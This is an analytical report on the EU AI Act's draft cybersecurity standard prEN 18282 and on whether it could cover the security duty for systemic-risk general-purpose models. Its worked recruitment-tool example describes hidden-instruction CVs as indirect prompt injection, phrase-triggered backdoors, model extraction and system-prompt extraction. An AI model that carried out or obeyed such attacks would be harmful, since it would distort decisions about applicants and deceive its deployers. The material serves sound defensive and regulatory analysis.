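# Can the EU's cybersecurity standard for high-risk AI systems secure general-purpose AI models?

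## What is the standard, and which two security duties are being compared?

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of 13 June 2024, is the bloc's general law on AI. It sets out in broad terms what AI providers must achieve and leaves much of the technical detail to standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. One of these standards, "Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems", is still a draft, numbered prEN 18282 (the "pr" marks a draft). The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, are preparing it for AI systems that the Act treats as high-risk.

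The Act also places a security duty on the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models, but there is no finished or draft standard for that duty. Whether the draft standard for high-risk systems could cover it depends on how much the two duties have in common.

### AI systems and general-purpose models

Under the Act, an AI system is a working product that takes in input and infers from it a prediction, a recommendation, a decision or a piece of content. One example in the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, is software that sorts CVs for recruiters. A model is the trained component inside such a product. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, notes in its definitions that a model forms part of a system, together with other components such as data processing and interfaces.

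A general-purpose model, such as Google's Gemini, can competently do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many different products. Nobody can say in advance whether Gemini will be used to summarise football reports or rank job applicants, so the Act could hardly regulate it by use. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

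The Act treats two kinds of AI system as high-risk. The first is a system whose use is listed in Annex III, which covers recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and similar decisions about people. The second is a system that is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. The Commission's example of a safety component is AI in robot-assisted surgery. The high-risk rules now start on different dates for the two kinds.

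The extra duties for general-purpose models depend on "systemic risk", which Article 51 of the Act defines. A model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the 2024 text presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). A provider whose model crosses that threshold, or is going to, must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, based on factors such as the model's size, training data and number of users. It can also change the threshold as the technology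 changes.

### The two duties

Article 15 of the Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. Its fifth paragraph requires these systems to withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its use, its outputs or how well it performs. The protection must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. The paragraph also lists five AI-specific problems, and providers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks involving them.

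In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data, for instance by planting CVs with false ratings so that the CV-sorting tool learns to prefer a certain kind of applicant. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with a pre-trained component, for instance by hiding a backdoor in a model that the provider downloads. Adversarial examples, which the Act also calls model evasion, are inputs designed to cause a mistake, such as a CV with a hidden instruction to rank it first. Confidentiality attacks extract information that should stay secret, such as the personal data of earlier applicants. The last entry, model flaws, covers weaknesses that an attacker exploits rather than a kind of attack.

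The duty for models is much shorter. Under Article 55(1)(d), the provider of a systemic-risk model must ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not list attacks or describe what counts as adequate.

Recital 115 supplies some of the missing content. (Recitals are numbered explanations at the front of an EU law that guide its interpretation but create no duties of their own.) It lists dangers that providers should consider, including accidental leakage of the model, unauthorised release, theft, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and the circumvention of safety measures. Its suggested protections include securing the weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, and controlling both digital and physical access. The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and anyone who copies them can run the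 model. The recital also extends protection, if appropriate, over the model's entire life cycle, including the period before anyone outside the company has used it.

| | Article 15(5) | Article 55(1)(d) |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protection | A high-risk AI system | A systemic-risk model and its physical infrastructure |
| Who has the duty | The system's provider | The model's provider |
| Level of security | Appropriate to the circumstances and the risks | "Adequate" |
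| Named threats | Data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks, model flaws | In recital 115 only: leakage, unauthorised release, theft, cyberattacks, unauthorised access, circumvention of safety measures |
| Start of application | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Supporting document | The draft standard | A voluntary code of practice |

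The two lists overlap. For example, someone who persuades a chatbot to ignore its safety rules is circumventing a safety measure by using an input designed to make the model misbehave. But the core of each duty is different. Article 15(5) is mainly about behaviour: the system should keep working as its provider intended despite outsiders' attempts to interfere. Stealing a copy of a model's weights does not alter the original's use, outputs or performance, and of the attacks the article lists, only confidentiality attacks come close to covering it. An accidental leak involves no attacker, and an employee who releases a model without permission is not clearly a "third party".

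### Who writes the standard

CEN and CENELEC are private associations whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye. In June 2021 they set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) for artificial intelligence. Danish Standards provides the committee's secretariat. JTC 21's Working Group 5, which is responsible for cybersecurity, drafted prEN 18282.

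The experts in the working groups come from companies, research, consumer organisations and other non-governmental groups. CEN and CENELEC do not pay them. The experts may not reveal working drafts or the details of discussions under the confidentiality rules, according to *Standard Setting*, a guide to the process (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022, updated July 2025).

European Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings but do not take part in drafting. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, in reply to an inquiry that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. Five belonged to the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. One, whom the Commission described as less actively involved, came from the unit for cybersecurity and digital privacy policy.

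### From request to Official Journal

A European standard becomes a harmonised standard, with legal effect, only after a fixed series of steps. Pouget and colleagues count six.

1. The Commission issues a standardisation request, which fixes the parts of the law that the standards must cover and a delivery date.
2. A working group writes the draft and must reach consensus on it.
3. In the enquiry, the national standards bodies collect comments in their own countries, vote, and send the results back. The experts may accept comments, find a compromise or reject them. Very negative feedback can lead to a rewrite and a second enquiry. The experts may also simply drop material that has proved too controversial, so that the finished standard covers less than the Commission requested.
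4. The national bodies accept or reject the revised text in a formal vote, at which stage they should propose only minor edits.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
6. The Commission assesses it against the request and the Act. If the result is positive, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

The last step gives the standard its legal value, the presumption of conformity. Authorities then presume that a provider following the standard meets the duties it covers, unless they can show otherwise. The Commission's own staff assess the AI standards, whereas in other fields it has hired outside consultants. In a rehearsal the Commission held in February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts that existed at the time. Even after publication, the European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard, and the Commission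 can then restrict or withdraw the reference to it.

The European Commission issued the request behind prEN 18282 in May 2023 and replaced it in June 2025 to match the final text of the Act. The request lists ten areas, from risk management to conformity assessment, including cybersecurity, and the Commission describes the resulting standards as specific to high-risk AI systems. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research. It instead points providers of those models to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, whose Safety and Security chapter (the Code, from here on) is a voluntary way to show compliance with Article 55.

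JTC 21 could not easily have started work on models on its own initiative either. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that in September 2025 the technical board postponed all new AI projects not directly linked to the Commission's request. Those projects must wait until the enquiries on the requested standards are over and the working groups have dealt with the comments.

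### Where the draft stands

CEN and CENELEC missed the first delivery date for the whole set of standards, 30 April 2025, and the second, 31 August 2025. (The committee's own slides, in the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give the second date as August 2026.) In October 2025 the two organisations' technical boards responded with emergency measures, announced in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard that received a positive vote at enquiry could be published without a formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version. Someone who used the enquiry to propose a wider scope for prEN 18282 could therefore persuade the committee and still see the first edition published without the change.

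Work on the cybersecurity standard began on 2 October 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page from DIN, the German standards body. According to the same page, the project covers only security questions specific to AI, not conventional security, which is the protection of ordinary computers, networks, accounts and buildings. The enquiry opened on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date in the catalogue. In Germany the comment round ran until 15 July, according to DIN's sales page for the draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

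According to that page, DIN sells the draft at prices from 149.80 euros, which makes it harder for the public to assess. The free sample contains the foreword, the introduction, the scope, the table of contents and part of the definitions, but only the headings of the clauses that set out the requirements.

Since July, neither CEN-CENELEC nor the Commission appears to have published a result of the enquiry, an assessment of the draft or a new date. On 21 October 2026, European Parliament Research still listed the cybersecurity standard as under development. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness in how the AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

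The catalogue gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date, but such dates are unreliable. For EN 18286, a quality management standard from the same committee, the catalogue entry during the enquiry, CEN's *prEN 18286*, gave a publication date of 31 January 2027, but CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026.

EN 18286 is also the only AI Act standard to have completed the whole process, so it gives a rough idea of how long prEN 18282 might take. Its enquiry opened on 30 October 2025. It did go through a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to CEN's later entry, *Artificial intelligence – Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It took legal effect 349 days after the enquiry opened, on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system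 for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would take legal effect in the second half of April 2027. One case is weak evidence, though, and a bad enquiry result would add months.

### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. The EU postponed both dates, mainly because the standards and the national authorities were not ready in time. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.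 The amendments also allow the Commission to limit some requirements for Annex I systems, including those in Article 15, where product law already gives equal or better protection.

The amending regulation did not suspend or defer the model duties, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, including through fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers of newer systemic-risk models already have an enforceable duty to ensure adequate security, at least a year before any provider of a high-risk system has to meet Article 15(5).

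## What does the draft standard ask a provider to do?

The draft standard mostly describes a process. To judge by the table of contents, a provider has to establish what its AI system consists of and how people will use it, look for weaknesses and threats, decide which of the resulting risks matter, take measures against them, test the system and document each step.

CEN-CENELEC's free sample shows only the headings and page numbers of the requirements (clauses 5 to 12, pages 17 to 42) and of the annexes, so it is harder to judge how detailed they are.

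The scope repeats the five AI-specific problems of Article 15(5) almost word for word. It has hardly changed since the original proposal for the standard, which appears on a consultation page of the British standards body BSI, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*. According to the scope, the standard will also provide objective criteria for deciding whether a given measure is good enough, which are not in the article.

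### An example: a tool that ranks applicants

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. It has downloaded a large language model (a model trained on huge amounts of text to produce text) from another developer and trained it further on old applications and the marks recruiters gave them. When a new CV arrives, the tool looks up the job description in a database and passes both texts to the model, which returns a score. The legal analysis *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) classifies such a tool as high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III, regardless of how its provider describes the technology.

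Under the Act, the company is the provider and the employers who buy the tool are its deployers. The applicants are outsiders who can send the tool any document.

### Assets, weaknesses and threats (clauses 5 to 8)

Clause 5, "Cybersecurity framework for the AI system", is less than two pages long. Its subheadings mention the relationship between threats, vulnerabilities and measures, the required outcomes, and documentation. The public definition of cybersecurity for AI systems gives some idea of what the framework is for. The definition is close to the wording of Article 15(5), but also covers attempts to compromise the system's security properties.

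Clause 6, again going by its headings, is about the system's situation. The definitions distinguish the system's "environment", meaning all the long-term physical, digital and organisational factors that affect security, from "circumstances", which are short-term conditions that enable or shape a risk. The recruitment tool's environment includes the public web form through which strangers send it files. A relevant circumstance might be a job advert that attracts ten thousand applications in a week, when no recruiter has time to check the scores by hand.

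One subheading of clause 6 refers to "cybersecurity-relevant assets", the things that need protection. The list of these assets limits what counts as an attack under the draft, because CEN-CENELEC define an attack as an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to access or use it without authorisation.

Annex D, headed "AI-specific assets", presumably helps the provider to draw up the list of assets. It is only two pages long, but it is normative, so it is part of the requirements. Annexes A to C are informative and, according to their headings, contain explanatory guidance, recommended organisational controls and a list of related standards. For the recruitment tool, an obvious list of assets would include the model's weights, the old applications with their marks, the database of job descriptions, the system prompt (the standing instructions that the company gives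 the model) and the software that connects these parts. All of these appear somewhere in the public definitions, but whether Annex D also lists them is not public.

Clauses 7 and 8 deal with vulnerabilities and threats. A threat is, roughly, what someone might do to the system, and a vulnerability is the weakness that would let them succeed. Both clauses have headings for an identification process, what counts as AI-specific, and the links between threats, vulnerabilities and measures.

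In the example, the most obvious threat is an applicant who wants a better score than their CV deserves. The public definitions describe two kinds of weakness that could help:

- A model flaw is a weakness in the design, architecture, configuration or implementation of the model. The language model receives the company's instructions, the job description and the CV as one long text, and nothing reliably stops it from treating a sentence in the CV as an instruction.
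- An operational vulnerability is a weakness in the environment, configuration or use of the system. The web form may accept a CV with white text on a white background, which the model reads and the recruiter does not see.

### Which risks count (clause 9)

The headings of clause 9 cover how to determine which cybersecurity risks are relevant, when to accept a risk, and how this connects to the control of the system's other risks. According to the introduction, the draft's methods identify security risks that the provider can then consider in its overall risk management. The draft does not set up its own risk management system. The same committee covers overall risk management in a separate draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

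The public definition of a cybersecurity risk fits the recruitment tool badly. Under that definition, risk is the potential for loss or disruption caused by an incident, expressed as a combination of the size of the loss and its probability. A note to the definition, based on a general information security standard, refers to harm to an organisation. But if an applicant cheats their way to the top of the ranking, the harm falls on better applicants who never get an interview, and the company that sells the tool may lose nothing.

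The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house research service, had warned against this kind of definition in 2024. Its brief on the new standards, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, criticises existing international standards for focusing on the objectives of the organisations that use AI. According to the brief, standards for the Act should instead address risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

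The draft's introduction mentions all three of those risks, and the heading of clause 9.3 contains a link to "AI system risk control measures", through which the assessment could include harm to applicants. But a provider who relied only on the definition of cybersecurity risk could easily give an unfair ranking too little weight.

### Five attack families and five functions (clause 10)

Clause 10, "Select and implement measures", is the longest part of the draft and takes up nearly half of the pages with requirements. It has a section for each of the five problems in Article 15(5), and each section has one subclause for each of five functions. Only the headings of these 25 subclauses are public.

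| Attack family | Prevent | Detect | Respond | Resolve | Control | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 10.1.1 | 10.1.2 | 10.1.3 | 10.1.4 | 10.1.5 | 24–26 |
| Model poisoning | 10.2.1 | 10.2.2 | 10.2.3 | 10.2.4 | 10.2.5 | 26–28 |
| Adversarial attacks or model evasion | 10.3.2 | 10.3.3 | 10.3.4 | 10.3.5 | 10.3.6 | 29–31 |
| Confidentiality attacks | 10.4.1 | 10.4.2 | 10.4.3 | 10.4.4 | 10.4.5 | 31–33 |
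| Model flaws | 10.5.1 | 10.5.2 | 10.5.3 | 10.5.4 | 10.5.5 | 34–35 |

The missing number, 10.3.1, is a subclause headed "General". The German edition of CEN-CENELEC's draft lacks this subclause, so its numbers in that row are one lower.

The definitions of the attack families are public, and some are broader than the wording of the Act.

Article 15(5) covers only the manipulation of training data, but the draft's definition of data poisoning also includes manipulation of data that the system uses or looks up while running. Under the draft's definition, someone who breaks into the recruitment tool's database and adds to a job description a requirement that only one applicant meets is poisoning data, even though the model was not trained on the altered data.

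In **model poisoning**, the attacker manipulates the model itself. The Act mentions only pre-trained components, but the draft's definition adds the model's parameters, architecture and training process. The attack can create hidden behaviour, such as making a language model give a high score to any CV containing a certain phrase. The draft also defines a "model deserialization attack", in which malicious code hidden in a model runs when somebody loads the model. This is a concern for a company that downloads its model, but the public text does not assign the attack to a family.

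**Adversarial attacks or model evasion.** An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes the system behave in a significantly different and unwanted way. The draft gives the example of artificial noise that misleads image recognition. An applicant might similarly replace a few words with near-synonyms until the score jumps. Model evasion is a broader term for any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on specific inputs or classes of input.

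In a **confidentiality attack**, the attacker extracts, infers or reconstructs sensitive information about the training data, the model's parameters or the system's inner workings, including its system prompt. The notes list three techniques. Model inversion reconstructs training data from a model's answers. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training data, which could reveal to an employer that one of its staff had applied for a job elsewhere. Model extraction copies a model by asking it many questions and studying the answers.

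**Model flaws** are the weaknesses in the model described above, once someone exploits them. This row overlaps with the others. For example, a hidden instruction in a CV is an input that makes the model go wrong, but it works because of a flaw in the model.

These five families follow the law closely. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) split the Act's rules for high-risk systems into 87 requirements and looked for the AI-specific risks behind them. They derived the same five from the list in Article 15(5).

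Each of the five functions is a kind of "measure", meaning a technical or organisational action that addresses an identified risk or ensures compliance. Only the definitions of "detect" and "control" are public. "Detect" means identifying an attack or attempted attack by monitoring the system or looking for unusual data and behaviour, and it can happen during training, deployment or operation. "Control" means limiting, containing or managing the consequences over time so that the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk. The free text ends partway through definition 3.2.35, before the definitions of "prevent" (3.2.37), "respond" (3.2.38) and "resolve" (3.2.40).

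If a CV contains a hidden instruction, detection would mean noticing the instruction or the strange score it causes. Control would mean limiting the damage while the tool stays in use, so that one manipulated CV does not spoil the ranking for every other vacancy. If the other three words have their ordinary meanings, prevention would mean keeping the instruction from working, response would mean acting once the company discovers it, and resolution would mean removing the cause. The specific measures the draft requires for these tasks are not public.

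The 25 subclauses cannot be very detailed, because they share about eleven pages, less than half a page each. Those on responding to model flaws, resolving them and controlling them all begin on page 35. The draft's introduction also allows a provider to use an alternative where a specific technique is "not reasonably attainable" and justify it in the technical documentation. Two companies with similar recruitment tools could therefore follow the same 25 subclauses and end up with quite different protections.

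### The short clause on generative models (clause 10.6)

Clause 10.6, "Threats related to generative AI models (including LLMs)", follows the grid. It begins on page 35 and clause 11 begins on page 36, so it is unlikely to be longer than a page. It has no subclauses for the five functions. The recruitment tool's provider would probably turn to this clause first, because the tool is built on a large language model.

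Two of the public definitions are especially relevant to such models. In a direct prompt injection, an attacker types instructions into the system to make it behave contrary to its intended use. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instructions in material the system will later process, such as a document or a web page. A CV with a hidden instruction is an indirect injection because the tool, not the applicant, passes the document to the model.

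It is unclear where in clause 10 this attack belongs. A hidden instruction to award full marks fits model evasion, but it fits the definition of an adversarial example poorly because it is hardly a "small perturbation". Depending on the text under the headings, the provider might have to follow clause 10.3 with its five functions, clause 10.6, or both.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* attributes to prEN 18282 the example of an email assistant that needs access to read messages but not to send or delete them. The paper dates from April 2026, before the enquiry version of the draft came out, so the example may have changed or disappeared since. According to the paper, an instruction such as "do not delete files" is not a security control, because the model may not follow it, so the software around the model has to withhold the ability to delete them. In the recruitment tool, the model would be able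 to read a CV and return a score, but it would have no access to the functions that send rejections or edit applicants' records. A hidden instruction could then still distort a score but could do little else.

### Testing and documentation (clauses 11 and 12)

Clause 11 is about three and a half pages long, and its headings largely follow the attack families. They cover poisoning resistance testing, adversarial testing, confidentiality testing and "model or algorithm exploitation testing", which presumably corresponds to model flaws. The clause has no separate heading for generative models.

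Three of the other headings are informative even without the text below them.

The phrase "life cycle triggers" suggests that certain events require new tests. Switching the recruitment tool to a newer version of the language model would probably be one.

"Attacker knowledge assumptions" are a tester's assumptions about whether the attacker sees only the system's output or also knows how the system works inside. The second assumption is stricter, and it is realistic in this example. If the company could download the language model, an applicant can probably download it too and test manipulated CVs on it at home.

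"Composite and red-team testing" probably means tests in which people play the attacker and combine several methods. For example, an applicant might first get the tool to reveal its system prompt, which is a confidentiality attack, and then write a CV that exploits the wording of that prompt. Testing each family of attacks separately could miss this combination.

The last heading in the clause, "Acceptance criteria", is on page 39. Two other testing subclauses and clause 12 start on the same page, so the criteria for passing a test cannot be much longer than a few lines.

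Clause 12 requires documentation, with headings that cover the earlier steps (circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and testing) and a final heading for the instructions for use, which the deployer receives. The other records mainly interest those who check the provider's work. Danish Standards' *Public Enquiry Seminar*, an invitation to a webinar on the draft in May 2026, lists public authorities and notified bodies (the organisations that certify products) among the intended audience.

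The clauses on process and documentation (5 to 9 and 12) take up roughly ten of the 26 pages of requirements, a larger share than one would expect from Article 15. When Schnitzer and colleagues had four raters sort the 87 requirements by type, only 27 directly addressed an AI-specific risk, while 40 were about processes and 20 about documentation. In Article 15, six of the eight requirements addressed such a risk. The raters all came from one institution and had backgrounds in AI engineering and research, so lawyers might have sorted some requirements differently.

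### How the draft compares with the JRC's expectations

In its 2024 brief, the JRC also said the cybersecurity standard should mainly set essential requirements for assessing security risks and planning how to reduce them. The JRC accepted that a standard cannot prescribe concrete measures for every AI system in advance, but it can set specific security objectives and specify how providers should verify them through testing. The JRC expected existing standards, such as the ISO/IEC 27000 family, to be most relevant to ordinary IT infrastructure, and the draft likewise leaves conventional security to other standards.

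The draft's outline matches most of this. Clauses 6 to 9 cover risk assessment, clause 10 measures and clause 11 testing. The grid also has a place for every attack and every function in Article 15(5). This fits the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which later called for specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements" of that paragraph.

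The match is less clear for the security objectives. The JRC wanted the standard to set them mainly for the whole system, especially where protections for a single component, such as the model or a dataset, cannot work perfectly. In the recruitment tool, for example, no developer can currently guarantee a component objective such as "the model never obeys an instruction in a CV". But the company can use the software around the model to meet a system objective such as "no CV can change another applicant's record", and a tester can check that it does.

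Judging by its headings, the draft is organised more around individual attacks than the JRC recommended. Clause 10 sorts its measures by type of attack, and most of clause 11 does the same for tests. The scope also refers to a "vulnerability-related goal", which sounds like an objective for one weakness at a time. Some of the public text suggests a focus on the whole system. The introduction describes the aim as the resilience of the AI system, and the draft defines "control" as keeping the system running despite an attack. If the draft does set objectives for the whole system, they are most likely in clause 5.3, "Required outcomes", which is less than a page long.

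The JRC also asked for clear and explicit requirements, noting that guidance alone cannot give a provider the presumption of conformity. The main difference between the draft and ISO/IEC 27090, an international document on the same subject from which the draft adapts its definitions of data poisoning and model theft, is that the draft contains requirements. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, ISO/IEC 27090 contains only guidance and no testable requirements. A reader would need the draft's full text to judge how precise its requirements are. In its request, the European Commission asked for testing methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable.

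Finally, the JRC wanted the standards on cybersecurity, data quality and robustness to be closely coordinated and to refer to one another where appropriate. The draft's introduction says that providers should use it together with the other harmonised standards for the Act, but clause 2 states that it has no normative references, meaning other documents that a user must also apply. The Commission told CEN and CENELEC in its request to avoid long chains of such references, which is a reason to keep them few. But the company behind the recruitment tool would need to meet the data quality rules and guard against data poisoning for the same past applications, and it may have to work out for itself how the two sets of requirements fit together.

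## Would following the standard give a model provider any legal cover?

A company that followed prEN 18282 to protect a systemic-risk model would gain no presumption of conformity with Article 55, even after the finished standard appears in the Official Journal. The main reason is that the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for a standard on high-risk AI systems, rather than general-purpose models. The company could still offer its work under the standard as evidence of adequate security, but the Commission would be free to disagree.

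### How the presumption works

If an authority doubts that the recruitment tool has appropriate protection against data poisoning, the company that sells it has to explain which benchmark it used and why that benchmark was good enough. If the company has followed a harmonised standard, the burden of proof falls on the authority instead, according to the European Commission. The authority could still show that the company did not follow the standard properly, or that the tool falls short of the Act even though the company did.

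Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, providers that follow all or part of a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the Act's requirements, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". Providers therefore need to know which clause covers which legal duty, which every harmonised standard sets out in an annex.

The European Commission's standardisation request of June 2025, *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), sets the rules for this annex. The drafters must separate the clauses that a provider needs for compliance from the rest. If the standard covers a relevant requirement only partly, or not at all, the annex must identify the gap. If a clause only refers to another standard for a legal requirement, the drafters cannot claim that the clause covers that requirement. Where the standard defines a term differently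 from the Act, the annex must state that the Act's definition prevails.

The resulting benefit can be narrow. EN 18286, the quality management standard that has already completed the process, is intended to provide a presumption of conformity with Article 17, according to Smith's newsletter post about its enquiry, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. A company that follows all of EN 18286 still has no presumption of conformity with Article 15(5).

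In prEN 18282 the matching annex is Annex ZA. The foreword describes it as an integral part of the document, but CEN-CENELEC's free sample contains only its heading. The annex is about three pages long, since it starts on page 52 and the bibliography starts on page 55. It has no legal effect yet. The catalogue entry for the draft, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), links the draft to the AI Act but marks it "Not Harmonized", so even the provider of a high-risk system cannot yet use it to claim a presumption of conformity.

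Some of those providers may never need the standard for that purpose. The amendments of July 2026 added a shortcut to Article 42 for high-risk systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. If such a system meets certain conditions in that law, it counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a web edition of the amending regulation from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, includes the text. The shortcut covers only high-risk systems, so it does not help anyone with Article 55.

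### What the Act offers model providers

Article 40 covers general-purpose models as well as systems, and its presumption of conformity extends to the duties in Chapter V, including those in Article 55. A harmonised standard for the security of systemic-risk models is therefore legally possible.

The same article requires the Commission to request standards "without undue delay". For high-risk systems, the requests must cover all the requirements. For models, the EU AI Act adds "as applicable", which seems to leave the Commission some choice about when to ask and for what. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for any model standards. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that it wanted to test the Code first.

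Under Article 55(2), the provider of a systemic-risk model may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A provider that does not adhere to an approved code must use other adequate means to show that it complies, and the Commission assesses those means. Once a harmonised standard covers the duty, a provider can follow it instead and be presumed to comply.

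The Code does not give its signatories this benefit. They can use the Code as a recognised way to show compliance, but the authority does not start by presuming that they comply. The European Commission describes codes of practice and harmonised standards as similar practical tools, but calls the presumption "unique to harmonised standards", although it can also adopt common specifications, its own technical rules, with the same effect.

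Model providers already have to answer questions about their security. The lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. The Commission asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies.

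The publication of prEN 18282 probably would not end model providers' ability to rely on the Code. Article 55(2) lets them rely on a code only until a harmonised standard appears, but Recital 117 refers to a standard that the AI Office has assessed as suitable to cover the relevant obligations. A standard for Article 15(5) does not fit that description. There is also a loose precedent in EN 18286. A week after it became a harmonised standard, European Parliament Research still described the Commission as pointing model providers to the Code.

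### Why this draft does not fit

The European Commission's request behind prEN 18282, C(2025) 3871, is limited by its title to high-risk AI systems and does not mention Article 55. The Commission asked for technical specifications of Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for those systems, and of Articles 17 and 43, on quality management and conformity assessment. For cybersecurity, it asked for the specifications to cover Article 15(5) and take "due account" of the security requirements in the Cyber Resilience Act.

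The Commission seems to have deliberately left the duties for general-purpose models out of its request. The request's recitals explain the presumption in Article 40 but include only the half about high-risk systems. The Commission also named three chapters of the Act for the drafters to consider throughout their work, and Chapter V, on models, was not one of them. The JRC had already pointed out in 2024 that the first request excluded the duties for general-purpose models, and the Commission kept the same scope when it replaced that request in 2025. The JRC did want the standards to work for high-risk systems that contain a general-purpose model, but in that case the standard supports the system provider's duty and does not change the model provider's.

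CEN-CENELEC kept to their instructions. The objective stated in the draft's introduction is to support the cybersecurity requirements for AI systems under Article 15(5). In their project description, they name organisations that put high-risk systems on the market or into service as the main audience.

The heading of Annex ZA supports the same conclusion. It refers to the Act's "essential requirements", the term that the Commission's request uses for Articles 9 to 15. Article 40 uses a different term, "obligations", for the duties of model providers. A heading is weak evidence, but the annex is unlikely to match any clause to Article 55.

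The committee could try to add Article 55(1)(d) to the annex, but the Commission assesses the finished standard against its request, and a claim to cover Article 55 would go beyond that request. The Commission would most likely demand that the claim be removed or leave it out of the reference. The new line would also add no security measures to the standard's clauses.

The request expires on 28 February 2027. Even if prEN 18282 moved as fast as EN 18286, it would take legal effect after that date. The Commission might therefore have to extend the request or replace it again. It replaced the first request in June 2025, partly to set a later expiry date. An extension alone would not change the request's scope.

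### Could a provider argue for a wider reading?

Several passages in the draft, the Code and the Act seem to offer a model provider a way in.

Under Principle 1 of the four interpretive principles in the draft's introduction, the document applies to high-risk AI systems and "can also apply" to other AI systems. But this extension only adds more systems, and a model is just one part of a system. The word "can" is also weaker than it may look, since according to a note in the definitions it "represents a possibility".

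Principle 1 could still be somewhat useful to Google, for example, which offers Gemini both as a model for other companies to build on and as a chatbot app. The app is an AI system, and Google could apply the standard to it even though a general chatbot is not normally high-risk. Some of the resulting tests, such as whether users' prompts can make the app break its safety rules, would also be relevant to the model. Google could show the results to the AI Office as evidence of good practice. Google would not gain a presumption of conformity, because Article 15(5) does not apply to an app that is not high-risk, and following the standard for the app would not change the model's legal position.

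The draft's definition of "provider" includes anyone who develops "a general-purpose AI model" and places it on the market. CEN-CENELEC copied this definition from Article 3(3) of the Act, which uses it for the rules on both systems and models. It had little choice, because the Commission's request forbids harmonised standards from contradicting the Act's definitions. The wording therefore doesn't show that CEN-CENELEC decided to cover model companies.

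The draft does not appear to define general-purpose models separately. The cross-reference after the term leads to the entry for "AI model", which covers models of every kind. More importantly, a definition only establishes what a term refers to. The scope and requirements determine what a provider has to do, and the scope mentions only high-risk systems.

The definition therefore doesn't help a model company show that it complies with Article 55. A company can be a provider of both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system. If Google sold a recruitment tool built on Gemini, it could follow the finished standard and gain a presumption of conformity for the tool, but it would have to show separately that Gemini was adequately protected.

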